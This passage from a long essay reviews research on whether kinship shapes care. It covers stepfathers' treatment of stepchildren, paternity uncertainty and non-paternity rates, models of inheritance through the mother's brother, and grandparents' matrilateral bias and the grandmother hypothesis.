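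Single fathers had violent convictions about as often as stepfathers, but none killed a child in a conflict with that child. This suggests that a violent past isn't the whole explanation. But so few children live with single fathers that we would expect only two or three such killings even at the stepfathers' rate.

### Stepchildren and other bereaved children

Researchers may also blame a stepparent for harm that the earlier loss of a parent had already done. Schacht, Meeks and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the effects of losing a parent and gaining a stepparent in *Was Cinderella just a fairy tale?*, using records of more than 400,000 people in Utah between 1847 and 1940. Most stepfamilies there formed after a death, so the researchers could compare bereaved children whose surviving parent remarried with bereaved children whose parent didn't.

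Losing a mother in childhood raised a child's risk of dying. The surviving parent's remarriage didn't raise that risk further, and stepchildren survived better than their half-siblings in the same family. In *Not So Wicked After All?* (2021), Schacht, of East Carolina University, argues that stepparents invest in stepchildren because they want the new household to succeed. Stepchildren also helped look after their younger half-siblings, which gave the stepparent a reason to value them.

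These results are good evidence against the idea that a stepparent's arrival generally endangers a child, but weaker evidence against the Cinderella effect. Deaths from all causes are a poor measure of violence, because even the Canadian rate would have added only about one death a year per 3,000 stepchildren. The main comparison also doesn't show how stepparents treated stepchildren relative to their own children. A stepfather who gives a stepchild half of what he gives his own children may still leave it much better off than it was with a widowed mother struggling alone. Widowed parents with healthy children and some property may also have found it easier to remarry.

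The effect of a stepparent seems to depend on the setting. Kai Willführ and Gagnon used church registers to follow thousands of children in Québec and in East Frisia, north-west Germany. Willführ concluded that "step-parents are not always evil" (press release, Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, 2013). *Parental Investment by Birth Fathers and Stepfathers* (Pettay, Danielsbacka and colleagues, 2023) cites other historical studies, which found that a widow's remarriage often improved the family's resources but was sometimes associated with higher child mortality.

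### Time, money and courtship

If killings are the extreme of a general difference in affection, ordinary stepfathers should also give less time and money than genetic fathers. The evidence for this is more consistent and comes from typical families rather than violent ones. Daly and Wilson cite American surveys in which stepchildren received less support for food, medical and dental care, and higher education than other children in families with the same income. In a Trinidadian village, Mark Flinn observed that stepfathers spent less time with children than genetic fathers did, and that more of their interactions were hostile. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, Frank Marlowe saw stepfathers mind their stepchildren in camp but never play with them.

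Pettay and colleagues used a German survey in which people aged roughly 17 to 39 rated their fathers and stepfathers. On a scale from 0 to 4, financial help averaged 1.45 from genetic fathers who were still with the mother, 1.09 from genetic fathers who had separated from her, and 0.84 from stepfathers. Average closeness for the same three groups was 2.98, 2.52 and 2.18. People felt least close to stepfathers on average, but many still felt fairly close to theirs. The researchers couldn't adjust for the men's incomes or for any other children they were supporting.

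Kinship can't explain why stepfathers help at all, so evolutionary researchers usually explain their care as mating effort, a way to win or keep the mother. Daly and Perry draw on Sievert Rohwer's work on birds. A bird's new mate may kill a predecessor's chicks, ignore them or help to feed them. Rohwer expected helping to be more common where suitable mates are scarce and pairs stay together for years, because a parent with chicks can then refuse to pair with a mate who won't help. Human couples often stay together for years, and high death rates among young adults must have created many stepfamilies in the past.

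This account fits several details of how stepfathers behave. In Flinn's village, men treated their own children and their stepchildren more alike when the mother was present. In a Swedish interview study that Pettay and colleagues describe, people stayed in touch with former stepchildren only if they were still on good terms with the child's parent. A father's care may also be partly mating effort, which would help explain why German fathers gave less after separating from the mother. A stepfather may still be sincerely fond of a child because he loves its mother, and one would expect him to make more effort when she is watching even without an evolutionary explanation. Unlike stepfathers, adoptive parents usually set out to find a child.

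### How much is left for relatedness

The best way to allow for selection is to compare how the same adults treat different children. Daly and Wilson report three North American studies of abusive families that contained both stepchildren and children of the current couple. Only the stepchildren had been abused in all 10 families in one study, 9 of 10 in another and 19 of 22 in the third. The couple's poverty and the stepparent's temper were the same for all the children in each home. The stepchildren were nearly always the eldest, whereas in families without stepchildren the youngest were slightly more likely to be victims. But an older child who misses an absent parent may quarrel more with the adult who has replaced that parent.

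Temrin describes a study of men with police records for domestic violence who lived with both stepchildren and genetic children. At any given level of antisocial behaviour, their odds of assaulting a stepchild were twice their odds of assaulting a genetic child. *Is the Wicked Stepmother Just a Fairytale?* finds milder differences between American half-siblings in the same home, where one lives with both genetic parents and the other with one genetic parent and a stepparent. The results support the explanation that adults treat stepchildren and genetic children differently, rather than the explanation that troubled people form stepfamilies.

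Hardship still accounts for much of the violence. *Physical abuse of children by stepfathers in Colombia* reanalyses interviews with 86 fathers in Bogotá, half of whom had been reported for abuse. Stepfathers abused children considerably more than genetic fathers did, but conflict between the parents, the parents' own histories of abuse and the father's stress explained far more of the variation than the father's age did. Of these factors, the British estimate of six takes only age into account.

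Selection therefore probably explains most of the very large ratios, but not the whole effect. If the men's violent histories account for a further factor of about two in Britain, as they might in Sweden, a young child's risk of being killed by a stepfather it lives with would still be about three times its risk from a genetic father. This rough guess could be too low, because age and criminal records overlap, or too high, because stepfathers may differ in ways nobody has measured.

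Even the remaining effect needn't come from relatedness, since most stepfathers also missed the child's first months or years. In the German survey, stepfathers who had lived with a child for longer gave more. The predicted score for financial help rose from 0.69 for a stepfather who had never lived with the child to 1.23 for one who had lived with it for 15 years, slightly above the 1.13 for a separated genetic father after the same time. This fits both the nurture view and the proxy view. But couples who got on badly with the children may have split up sooner, so the stepfathers who stayed longest may have been the warmer ones.

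Stepfathers who move in before the birth can help to show whether stepchildren are at greater risk because they are unrelated to the stepfather or because he arrived late in their lives. Flinn observed several men in Trinidad who had begun living with a woman while she was pregnant by someone else. According to Daly and Perry, these men were more hostile to the child than other stepfathers, although they had known it from birth. If that holds in larger samples, early contact isn't enough to make a man feel like a father when he knows the child isn't his. Knowing this might matter because he cares about descent, or because the child reminds him of a rival.

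## Fathers, uncertain paternity and inheritance from the mother's brother

A stepfather knows that his wife's child isn't his, but other husbands usually assume that the child is theirs. Before genetic tests, a husband could judge paternity only from indirect signs, such as how often he and his wife had been apart and whether the baby looked like him. If men's care tracks relatedness, it should vary with these signs. Anthropologists have also long suspected that doubts about paternity explain why men in some societies leave their property to their sisters' children.

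If a husband has probability *p* of being the father of his wife's child, his average relatedness to the child is *p*/2, because it is 1/2 if he is the father and about 0 if he isn't. When *p* is 0.9, the average is 0.45. By Hamilton's rule, selection then favors his help if the benefit to the child is more than 2.2 times the cost to him, compared with 2 times for the mother. Slight doubts about paternity should therefore make little difference to a husband's care, but serious doubts should make a lot.

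### How often husbands are wrong

Anderson (2006), in *How Well Does Paternity Confidence Match Actual Paternity?*, gathered published paternity test results from many countries to find out how well men judge whether a child is theirs. Among men who were confident that they were the father, typically 1.7 per cent were wrong, or 3.3 per cent if he included studies whose methods were unclear. Both figures are well below the 10 per cent that people often quote for men in general. Among men who disputed their paternity, 29.8 per cent were not the father, so their doubts had some basis, but most of them were wrong. Non-paternity was no more common among men who were sure they weren't the father than among men who were only unsure enough to want a test.

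Men whose paternity is in dispute are unusual, so their test results are a poor guide to husbands in general. Geneticists can use the Y chromosome, which sons inherit from their fathers almost unchanged, to estimate how often recorded fathers were wrong across whole populations in the past. They find pairs of living men whose family records show the same male-line ancestor, and check whether their Y chromosomes match. Two men separated by 20 births would match about 82 per cent of the time if 1 per cent of recorded fathers were wrong, but only 12 per cent of the time if 10 per cent were.

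The Conversation's *The deep evolutionary links between monogamy and fatherhood are more complicated* reports that in the best genetic studies, 1 to 3 per cent of children had a biological father other than the presumed one. Historical research in Belgium and South Africa found similar rates, as did research on the present-day Dogon of Mali. The historical results are particularly useful because many of the births predate reliable contraception, which might otherwise explain the low rates. *The ethics and logistics of field-based genetic paternity studies* (Scelza, Atkinson and colleagues, 2020) gives a range of 1 to 5 per cent for Europe and America, but notes that there are hardly any figures for the rest of the world.

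One of the few exceptions is their own work among the Himba, who herd livestock in north-west Namibia. Himba husbands and wives often have to live apart for a time, and both commonly have other partners, with little stigma. The researchers tested families under a double-blind procedure designed with the community to limit the risks of disclosure. *High rate of extrapair paternity in a human population* reports that 48 per cent of the children had a father other than their mother's husband, and that 70 per cent of couples had at least one such child. An earlier estimate of the share of children, based on what people reported, was 17 per cent. The two samples may have differed, but the gap is a reason to be careful with reported paternity elsewhere.

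Himba men often know which children aren't theirs. They judged paternity correctly 73 per cent of the time, and according to The Conversation, most of their mistakes were thinking that another man's child was their own.

### Whether fathers' care follows their confidence

Many researchers have used a child's resemblance to its father to stand in for his confidence that the child is his, but Kermyt Anderson, Hillard Kaplan and Jane Lancaster asked American men directly. Men with low confidence reported being less involved in the child's schooling and spending less time with the child in groups. They were also more likely to divorce the mother. Prall and Scelza (2020), in *Why men invest in non-biological offspring*, point out that men reported low confidence for only 49 of 3,066 pregnancies. A man who suspects his wife is also likely to be unhappily married, and 49 cases are too few to separate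 the effects of doubt from those of a bad marriage.

Doubtful paternity is much more common among the Himba, who call a child *omoka* if its genetic father is someone other than the mother's husband. The husband is still the child's social father and has a duty to provide for it, even when he can't possibly be the genetic father. Families often arrange marriages for young girls, and in about a third of these the bride never goes to live with her husband. If she has children before marrying again, that husband still has obligations towards them.

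Prall and Scelza first told 16 men about imaginary fathers who favoured their own children over *omoka* children. These fathers gave their own children more meat or livestock, paid more for their own sons' marriages, or sent an *omoka* child to live with the wife's family. The men overwhelmingly disapproved, though they said such favouritism was fairly common. A father who did this could expect criticism and gossip, and might lose the child or his wife.

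Prall and Scelza then compared how *omoka* children and other children had fared. They relied mainly on fathers' statements about which children were theirs, and used the mother's or the grown child's statement when the father's was missing.

| Type of investment | Difference between *omoka* and other children |
|---|---|
| Gifts of livestock | Little or none |
| Payments for a son's marriage | Little or none |
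| Growth | *Omoka* girls somewhat lighter; no clear difference for boys |
| Sending the child to live elsewhere | More likely for *omoka* boys, but not for girls |

Prall and Scelza suggest that men discriminate a little in private but treat children equally where the neighbours can see, because unfairness would damage their reputation. One man explained that generous men are special at meetings and that people choose their chief for his generosity. Daughters also work hard from an early age and bring in marriage payments, which might explain why men keep *omoka* girls at home and send *omoka* boys away. The girls' lower weight may then be due to extra work rather than less food. The finding that men give equal gifts is also less certain than it looks, because it relies on what people reported, and men may have described what they ought to have given.

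These results show that men can support children they believe to be another man's, but the Himba ask little of fathers. A marriage payment is usually one or two cows and one or two smaller animals, and men provide little direct care. A man's herd is his most valuable property, and Inverse reports that most of it goes to his sister's sons when he dies.

### The paternity threshold

In matrilineal societies, people trace descent through women, and men commonly pass property and titles to their sisters' sons. Of the 186 societies in a standard worldwide sample, 31 are matrilineal (Holden, Sear and Mace, 2003, *Matriliny as daughter-biased investment*). When paternity is certain, a man's relatedness is 1/2 to his son and 1/4 to his sister's son, so the custom seems to favour the less closely related heir. In the 1970s, Richard Alexander and Penelope Greene calculated how low the probability of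 paternity, *p*, would have to be for the sister's son to be the closer relative, but their models gave different answers. Rogers (2013), in *Genetic relatedness to sisters' children has been underestimated*, showed that each answer is correct under its own assumptions.

A man's relatedness to his sister is 1/4 if they share only a mother and 1/2 if they also share a father. Let *h* be the chance that two siblings share a father. The man's expected relatedness to his sister is then (1 + *h*)/4, and his relatedness to her child is half of that, (1 + *h*)/8. His relatedness to his wife's child is *p*/2. He is therefore closer to his sister's child when

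(1 + *h*)/8 > *p*/2, or equivalently *h* > 4*p* − 1

In this formula, *p* depends on his wife's fidelity and *h* on his mother's. If the two generations behave alike, *h* can be calculated from *p*. If no other man fathers more than one of a woman's children, two siblings share a father only when both are the husband's, which has probability *p*², so *h* = *p*². The condition becomes *p*² − 4*p* + 1 > 0, which is true when *p* is below 2 − √3, or about 0.268. Rogers derives the other thresholds by changing the assumptions about who fathers the children who aren't the husband's.

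| Assumption | *h* | Sister's child is closer when *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| All wives are equally faithful, and no lover fathers two children of the same woman | *p*² | 0.268 |
| Some wives have children only by their husbands; the others have none by their husbands, and a different father for each child | *p* | 0.333 |
| All wives are equally faithful, and none has more than one lover | *p*² + (1 − *p*)² | 0.382 |
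| Each woman has all her children by one man, who may not be her husband | 1 | 0.5 |

Real populations presumably fall between the first and last rows. Even in the last row, a sister's child is more closely related than a wife's child only if husbands father fewer than half of their wives' children. In Europe *p* is between about 0.95 and 0.99, which makes a wife's child nearly twice as closely related as a sister's. Even among the Himba, whose measured rate of non-paternity is exceptionally high, the wife's child is slightly closer on average. Their *p* is 0.52, so a man's average relatedness is 0.26 to his wife's child and between 0.16 and 0.25 to his sister's.

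These averages matter less if a man can tell which children are his, and Rogers assumes that he can't. When a Himba man believes that a child isn't his, he is usually right, and his sister's child is then the closer relative. But he also has children who probably are his, and they are more closely related to him than his sister's children are. If he wanted to leave his cattle to his nearest kin, he would leave them to the children who are probably his.

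### Explanations that don't need such low confidence

If help has diminishing returns, even a man who is more closely related to his wife's children should usually give some help to his sister's. At a *p* of 0.9, his relatedness is 0.45 to his wife's child and about 0.23 to his sister's, so he might reasonably give a third of his help to his sister's child. This could explain why uncles help even where paternity seems fairly certain. *One piece of the matrilineal puzzle* (Starkweather and Keith, 2019) reports that among the Shodagor of Bangladesh, 39 per cent of families get help from a mother's brother, although divorce is fairly rare and people say that infidelity is too. But diminishing returns can't explain why a man would leave nearly everything to his sister's sons.

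John Hartung proposed in 1985 that men might benefit in the long run from leaving wealth to their sisters' heirs. Each step down the male line multiplies a man's relatedness to his heirs by *p*/2, while each step down the female line multiplies it by 1/2. His relatedness to his own great-grandson in the male line is therefore *p*³/8. Under the first assumption in the table, his relatedness to his sister's great-grandson in the female line is (1 + *p*²)/32. The sister's great-grandson is the closer relative if *p* is below 0.725. Holden and colleagues object that men who left their wealth to their own sons would have more descendants in the short term, so selection should favour them before the long-term advantage appeared.

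They suggest looking at inheritance from the grandparents' side instead. A woman is related to her daughter's children by 1/4 and to her son's by *p*/4, where *p* is the probability that her son is their father. Her husband's relatedness to each set of grandchildren is *p* times hers, so the ratio is the same. Both grandparents therefore do better by leaving wealth to a daughter, unless it would add more than 1/*p* times as many children to a son's family as to a daughter's. When a man's property passes to his sister's son, his parents' wealth supports him for life and then goes to their daughter's children.

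Holden and colleagues tested this in two African societies by comparing household wealth with the number of children people had for their age. The Gabbra of Kenya herd camels and leave them to sons. The relationship between wealth and fertility was 2.98 times as steep for Gabbra men as for women, so leaving camels to daughters would be better for parents' inclusive fitness only if *p* were below 1/2.98, or about 0.34. (The paper gives 0.36.) Among the Chewa of Malawi, where about 75 per cent of land passes from mother to daughter, the relationship was only 1.07 times as steep for men. Favouring daughters there is better if *p* is below 0.94, so husbands need to be mistaken about the paternity of only about one child in sixteen.

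This threshold is much easier to meet than 0.268, but the Chewa figure is less precise than it looks, because the slopes for men and women were too uncertain to rule out a moderate advantage for sons. Larger families may also farm more land because they have more workers and more people to feed, in which case the land didn't cause them to have more children.

The model explains why matrilineal inheritance is rare among herders. A man with livestock can pay for several wives, and herds need men to defend them, so livestock often benefit sons more than daughters. In a survey of 565 societies, David Aberle found that 47 of the 188 societies that farmed without ploughs or large livestock were matrilineal, compared with 19 of the 242 that kept herds. The Himba are among the exceptions. At their *p* of 0.52, grandparents should favour their daughters' children unless cattle benefit sons more than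 1.9 times as much as daughters. The model could therefore explain their custom, but nobody has yet shown that the ratio among the Himba is below 1.9.

The grandparents' interest doesn't explain why a man would comply after they die, since he would still rather leave the property to his own sons. But he may not be free to choose. As Live Science notes, women also have a say in inheritance, and relatives whom a man neglects may put pressure on him.

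Laura Fortunato approached the problem with game theory, which analyses how each person's best choice depends on what others do. The Royal Society's *When leaving your wealth to your sister's children makes sense* (2012) describes her finding that matrilineal inheritance benefits men with several wives. Such a man leaves his wealth to his sister's children, but each wife may have brothers who leave their wealth to his children. With three wives, his children could inherit from three families. Rogers notes that in Fortunato's model, selection can favour investing in a sister's children even if *p* is above 0.5. The explanation fits societies where men often have several wives, but doesn't easily apply where most have only one.

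### Shared households among the Mosuo

Mosuo husbands live with their sisters and only visit their wives, a custom that may have a different cause. *Communal breeding promotes a matrilineal social system* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2013) explains it by the fact that several women in each household bring up their children together and share its food. A man who works on his wife's farm therefore also feeds her sisters' children, who are unrelated to him, whereas in his sisters' household he is related to all the children he feeds.

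A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each household contains *n* sisters with equal numbers of children, and the children share the food equally. A man's average relatedness to the children in his wife's household is *p*/(2*n*), because only one in *n* is hers. In his sisters' household it is (1 + *h*)/8 for every child, however many sisters he has. If *p* is 0.9 and *h* is *p*², the averages are as follows.

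| Mothers in each household | Average relatedness to children in wife's household | Average relatedness to children in own household |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

With two mothers in each household the averages are almost equal, and with three the average is clearly higher in the man's own household. This would be true even if every wife were faithful. Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a fuller model that includes diminishing returns to farm work. In this model, men should work mostly at home once two or more sisters share a household, and low *p* mainly made men do less farm work overall and put more effort into attracting women.

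The 210 traditional households with visiting husbands had an average of 2.14 women of childbearing age each. Men worked more often on their own household's farm than on their wife's. Families reported that 97 per cent of mothers had had all their children by one man. The Himba results are a reason not to take such reports as proof of genetic paternity, but nothing suggests that *p* among the Mosuo is close to 0.268.

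*Communal breeding by women is associated with lower investment from husbands* (He, Rui and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea by recording who was working in the fields. Among 195 women with children under 15, the odds that the husband helped there were 41 per cent lower for each additional woman in the household who also had young children. The model predicts this, but a household with more women may also need less help. If that were the reason, men should also work less at home when they have more sisters with children. Among 261 men, the estimated reduction in the odds was 21 per cent, which was not statistically significant (the margin of error ran from a 41 per cent reduction to a 7 per cent increase). Less need for labour could therefore still explain part of the result.

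### How far custom carries the pattern

The general prediction about paternity has some support. Mark Flinn compared 288 societies in 1981 and found that paternity confidence was generally lower in matrilineal ones. He had to estimate it from ethnographers' reports of adultery and divorce. Matrilineal inheritance could also lower *p* itself, because a man whose heirs are his sister's sons has less reason to watch his wife. But the simple quantitative model, in which men favour a sister's child once that child becomes the closer relative, fails. About one society in six is matrilineal, yet the model requires values of *p* lower than any that researchers have measured in a whole population.

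The models that do better also depend on custom. Wu and colleagues assume that Mosuo sisters live together, and explain what a man should do given that arrangement. The arrangement is now changing, because tourism has given some couples enough income to set up their own home. In the survey, 31 per cent of the men had done so, and these couples also had their first child earlier. Economic development has also led several African societies to switch from matrilineal inheritance to leaving wealth to sons. Genes can't change that fast, so people must be adjusting their customs to new circumstances or copying others who have.

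Customs vary with livelihood, though. *Patrilineal segmentary systems provide a peaceful explanation for the post-Neolithic Y-chromosome bottleneck* reports that 47 per cent of farming and herding societies trace descent through men, compared with only 14 per cent of foraging societies. The link between livelihood and descent also holds among Bantu-speaking peoples after allowing for their shared history. Customs may therefore come to serve people's inclusive fitness even if nobody thinks about relatedness. But families who only wanted to protect their herds and see their sons married would also leave their cattle to sons.

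A Mosuo man's devotion to his sisters' children can also be explained without any sense of relatedness. The nurture view would attribute his care to growing up with their mother, living with the children since they were born, and belonging to a community that expects him to look after them. Comparisons among men who live under the same custom are therefore more informative about motives. Mosuo husbands help less in households where fewer of the children are theirs, and Himba families more often send away boys they believe another man fathered. Both differences fit a response to relatedness, but Himba men apparently give these boys as much livestock as they give their own sons.

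## Grandparents' investment and the grandmother hypothesis

A woman can be sure that her daughter's children are her genetic descendants. A man can be less sure of his son's children, because either he or his son may have unknowingly raised another man's child. Evolutionary researchers therefore expected relatives on the mother's side to invest more than relatives on the father's side, a pattern called matrilateral bias. Surveys show a strong matrilateral bias among grandparents, but doubtful paternity can explain only a small part of it.

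### Expected relatedness and actual care

When paternity is certain, all four grandparents have a relatedness of 1/4 to a grandchild. When it is uncertain, each father in the line of descent multiplies this by *p*, the probability that he is the genetic father. Expected relatedness is therefore 1/4 for the mother's mother, *p*/4 for the mother's father and the father's mother, whose lines each include one father, and *p*²/4 for the father's father, whose line includes two. At a *p* of 0.98, which is typical of Europe, these values are 0.25, 0.245 and 0.240.

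In 1996 Harald Euler and Barbara Weitzel published ratings by 1,857 German adults of how much each grandparent had cared for them in childhood. Among the 603 people with complete answers, the mother's mother came first, followed by the mother's father, the father's mother and the father's father. The order didn't depend on how far away the grandparents lived or how old they were.

Larger samples show the same order. Helle, Tanskanen and colleagues (2022), in *Matrilateral bias of grandparental investment in grandchildren persists*, used a national survey of pupils aged 11 to 16 in England and Wales. The percentages below leave out pupils who gave no answer about a grandparent, usually because that grandparent had died.

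| Grandparent | Expected relatedness (*p* = 0.98) | Looks after the child at least weekly | Sees the child daily | Child can depend on them "a lot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother's mother | 0.250 | 30% | 20% | 52% |
| Mother's father | 0.245 | 27% | 17% | 47% |
| Father's mother | 0.245 | 20% | 9% | 40% |
| Father's father | 0.240 | 18% | 7% | 36% |

The father's father is 4 per cent less closely related to the child than the mother's mother, but he is 40 per cent less likely to look after the child every week. The other two grandparents are also a problem for the theory. The mother's father ranks above the father's mother on every measure, even though their expected relatedness is the same and grandmothers generally do more childcare than grandfathers.

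Distance explains some of the difference, since 43 per cent of the mothers' mothers lived in the same town as the child, compared with 36 per cent of the fathers' mothers. But Thomas Pollet, Daniel Nettle and Mark Nelissen still found a difference after allowing for distance in a Dutch survey. The odds of seeing a grandchild a few times a week, rather than less than once a month, were about seven times as high for the mother's mother as for the father's mother.

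Comparing how the same grandmother treats different grandchildren gives better evidence still. In a Canadian study, M. S. Smith asked grandmothers who had grandchildren through both a daughter and a son how they divided their time. On average, the grandmothers lived equally far from both sets of grandchildren but spent 44 per cent more time with their daughters' children.

The extra time that relatedness alone would justify depends on how quickly additional hours lose value. At a *p* of 0.98, a daughter's children should get 2 per cent more time than a son's if proportional division is best, and 4 per cent more if the value of an additional hour falls only with the square root of the hours already given. Relatedness alone would justify a difference of 44 per cent only if the hundredth hour did nearly 80 per cent as much good as the first, which is hard to believe of babysitting.

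*p* may have been lower when the feelings behind grandparents' care evolved. But even if *p* had been 0.9, proportional division would give the daughter's children only 11 per cent more time. For it to give them 44 per cent more, *p* would have to be 0.69, and husbands would not have been the fathers of almost a third of their wives' children.

### Other reasons to favour a daughter's children

Perry and Daly argue in *A model explaining the matrilateral bias in alloparental investment* that doubtful paternity doesn't fully explain the bias, because a grandmother who minds a baby also helps its mother. If the mother uses the time and energy she saves to have another child sooner with the same husband, both grandmothers gain almost equally, so the bias can't come simply from a daughter's higher fertility. But she might instead help her sister's children, or later have a child with another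 man. Those children are her own mother's grandchildren and are unrelated to her mother-in-law.

Suppose that half the benefit of a grandmother's help goes to the child and half to its mother, who uses 30 per cent of her half for her sister's children or a later partner's. The father's mother then gains from only 85 per cent of the benefit. At a *p* of 0.98, the same help is worth 20 per cent more to the mother's mother, a much bigger advantage than doubtful paternity alone gives her. Proportional division would justify the full 44 per cent only if 29 per cent of the total benefit went to children related only to the mother's side. That seems a lot for couples who stay together, and Smith had excluded grandparents with a divorced child. It might be more realistic for ancestral families, in which many husbands died young, but no one knows how much of the benefit went to such children.

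Grandparents may also have to choose among several sets of grandchildren. Both men and women can be surest of their daughters' children, so a woman whose daughter has children may have less time for her son's. This could explain why the mother's father outranks the father's mother, since the child is one of his surest grandchildren, while she may have surer ones through a daughter. However, Smith also compared women who had grandchildren only through daughters with women who had them only through sons. Neither group had to choose between daughters' and sons' children, but the mothers' mothers still spent 33 per cent more time with their grandchildren than the fathers' mothers did. Having to choose therefore seems to account for about a quarter of the difference.

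Another proposal is that the sex chromosomes affect how much grandparents invest in each grandchild. A man gets his only X chromosome from his mother and passes it to all his daughters but none of his sons. For genes on that chromosome, a father's mother has a relatedness of 1/2 to her granddaughters and 0 to her grandsons, while a mother's mother has a relatedness of 1/4 to both. In *Do grandparents favor granddaughters*, Tanskanen (2009) derived the predictions that a father's mother should do more for her granddaughters than for her grandsons, and more for her granddaughters than their mother's mother does.

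In *Paternity uncertainty overrides sex chromosome selection for preferential grandparenting* (2006), Chrastil, Getz and colleagues tested whether grandparents' investment follows relatedness on the X chromosome. They used ratings from 1,344 Germans whose four grandparents had all lived until the respondent was seven, and an American survey of teenagers. They found no support for the idea. Molly Fox and colleagues, however, reported in 2010 that children's deaths in earlier populations followed relatedness on the X chromosome, so it may have had some effect. But it can't explain why people favour a daughter's children whether they are boys or girls.

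Sociologists explain the order of grandparents' investment without genes. *Predictors of Grandparental Investment Decisions in Contemporary Europe* describes two of their ideas, that women do most of the work of keeping families in touch and that parents control how much their children see of each grandparent. The mother's mother is connected to the child through two women, herself and the mother. The mother's father and the father's mother are each connected through one, and the father's father through none. Counting links of uncertain paternity gives the same ranking, so the ranking alone doesn't favour either explanation. If mothers usually arrange childcare, they may ask their own parents first, which would put the mother's father ahead of the father's mother.

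There is some evidence that women do maintain these ties. Tambellini, Danielsbacka and colleagues (2026), in *Widowhood and grandchild care*, followed 27,467 grandparents in Europe and Israel. Men looked after their grandchildren on about 13 fewer days a year shortly after their wives died, and 19 fewer two years later, whereas widows hardly cut back. Some of the care grandfathers give therefore seems to depend on their wives.

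Daughters may also encourage their parents' interest in the grandchildren. Busch, Olaisen and colleagues (2018), in *Do mothers also “manipulate” grandparental care?*, asked 87 Norwegians with grandchildren through both a son and a daughter whether either had ever told them that a grandchild looked or behaved like the grandparent. Fourteen remembered only their daughter saying so, and four only their son. Among those who had heard it from both, 13 thought their daughter said it more often or more strongly, and two thought their son did. The sample is small, and Busch and colleagues don't suggest that the daughters were consciously manipulating anyone.

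If the bias comes from a woman's closeness to her own mother, it should weaken where brides customarily live with their husbands' families, and to some extent it does. Gretchen Perry asked 86 mothers in rural Bangladesh who, besides themselves, looked after their children most. Paternal grandmothers made up 24 per cent of the people they named, and maternal grandmothers only 10 per cent. But the women always named the maternal grandmother when she lived in the same compound, which wasn't true of the paternal grandmother. Among the Oromo of Ethiopia, where most brides move to the husband's village, Mhairi Gibson and Ruth Mace found that older women visited their married daughters far more than their married sons, even when a son lived close by and the daughter lived in another village.

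The best-known exception is rural Greece, where Alexander Pashos found that people remembered more care from their father's mother than from their mother's mother, even when he classed the two as living equally far away. But he put a grandmother in the same house and one in a neighbouring village in the same distance class.

These findings suggest that local rules of descent and residence affect whom a grandmother can help more than whom she wants to help. They fit Holland's version of the nurture view better than Sahlins's, since a woman has usually brought up her daughter but not her daughter-in-law. They fit the proxy view as well as they fit Holland's. A woman who loves her daughter more than her son's wife will do more for her daughter's children without wondering whether her son fathered his wife's children. Selection may have strengthened that love because of doubtful paternity, or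 because of the wider benefits that Perry and Daly describe, but the ranking of grandparents by investment doesn't show that people think about either.

### When family circumstances change

The death of the mother's mother is a useful test because it doesn't change anyone else's relatedness to the child. Tanskanen, Helle and Danielsbacka (2023), in *Differential grandparental investment when maternal grandmothers are living versus deceased*, compared several proposed rankings using the same survey of English and Welsh pupils. The usual order fitted best when the mother's mother was alive. When she was dead, the best-fitting order put the mother's father level with the father's mother, and the father's father behind them. This ranking, which is the one expected from doubtful paternity alone, appeared because the father's mother invested more.

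Helle, Tanskanen and colleagues (2022), in *The interplay of grandparental investment according to the survival status*, estimated that a pupil had a 44 per cent chance of reporting that the father's mother usually gave money or other help if the mother's mother was alive, and a 52 per cent chance if she was dead. For the father's father, the figures were 40 and 48 per cent. But the mother's parents gave about the same whether or not the father's parents were alive. Nicholas Blurton Jones and his colleagues found a similar pattern among the Hadza, where the father's mother helps mainly when the mother's mother is dead.

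Under Hamilton's rule, relatedness stays the same but the benefit of helping rises, because the child has lost its main helper. A family may also simply turn to the other grandmother when the first is gone. The survey didn't follow families over time, and Helle and colleagues couldn't adjust for the grandparents' age or wealth.

Helle and colleagues counted how many of eight misfortunes each pupil had suffered, including a death in the family, the parents' separation, a parent in prison and poverty severe enough to qualify for free school meals. They estimated that a pupil with none had a 53 per cent chance of reporting that a grandparent usually gave money or help. For a pupil with all eight, the chance was 52 per cent for the mother's mother but 41 per cent for the father's parents. The difference between the two sides of the family narrowly missed statistical significance, and the estimates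 for eight misfortunes are an extrapolation, since pupils had suffered only 1.6 on average.

One explanation is that hardship reduces a child's chances of having descendants, and that grandparents who are less certain the child is related to them respond more strongly to this. But a difference in relatedness of 2 to 4 per cent could hardly make one grandparent indifferent to hardship and another sensitive to it. The parents' separation is a more obvious cause, because children often stay with their mother and see less of their father's family.

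Mothers' mothers also stand out when a child needs a new home. When Perry, Daly and Shane Macfarlan studied children whom a Canadian child-protection agency had placed with relatives, they found that more than 40 per cent had gone to the mother's mother. Grandparents who were still together came forward in almost equal numbers from both sides of the family. Among grandmothers with a new partner, more came from the mother's side, and among those living alone, far more did. These women were taking in children under harder conditions. Placements with the father's relatives also broke down twice as often as those with the mother's.

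Comparing grandparents with step-grandparents gives a much larger difference in relatedness, about 1/4 versus 0. Pettay, Coall and colleagues (2024), in *The role of mating effort and co-residence history in step-grandparental investment*, asked 2,494 parents in Germany about 4,238 grandparents and 486 step-grandparents. The step-grandparents gave less money and less childcare. Differences between the mother's and father's sides were much smaller. For example, the father's parents were about as likely as the mother's mother to give money.

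The nurture view implies that a step-grandparent who helped raise the child's parent should be more generous than one who arrived later. Pettay and colleagues found no such effect, although separated grandparents gave more if they had lived with their own child for longer. They suggest that step-grandparents help mainly to please their partner, as stepfathers may. But with only 486 step-grandparents of four kinds, they could have missed a modest effect of living together.

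### Living long after menopause

Women usually have their last child by their early forties but can live for decades afterwards. In other primates, fertility tends to end at about the same time as the rest of the body fails. The grandmother hypothesis, which Kristen Hawkes and her colleagues developed from fieldwork among the Hadza, is that selection lengthened women's lives because older women helped to raise their grandchildren. A grandmother who feeds a weaned child frees her daughter to have the next baby sooner. Her daughter then has more surviving children, who may inherit any genes that helped keep their grandmother strong.

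Hadza women gather far more food than they eat, and gather even more after menopause. They work hardest when their daughters have newborns, and more often live in camps with an adult daughter than with an adult son. Frank Marlowe found that a child's maternal grandmother does more childcare than anyone except the parents, although she spends over five hours a day looking for food.

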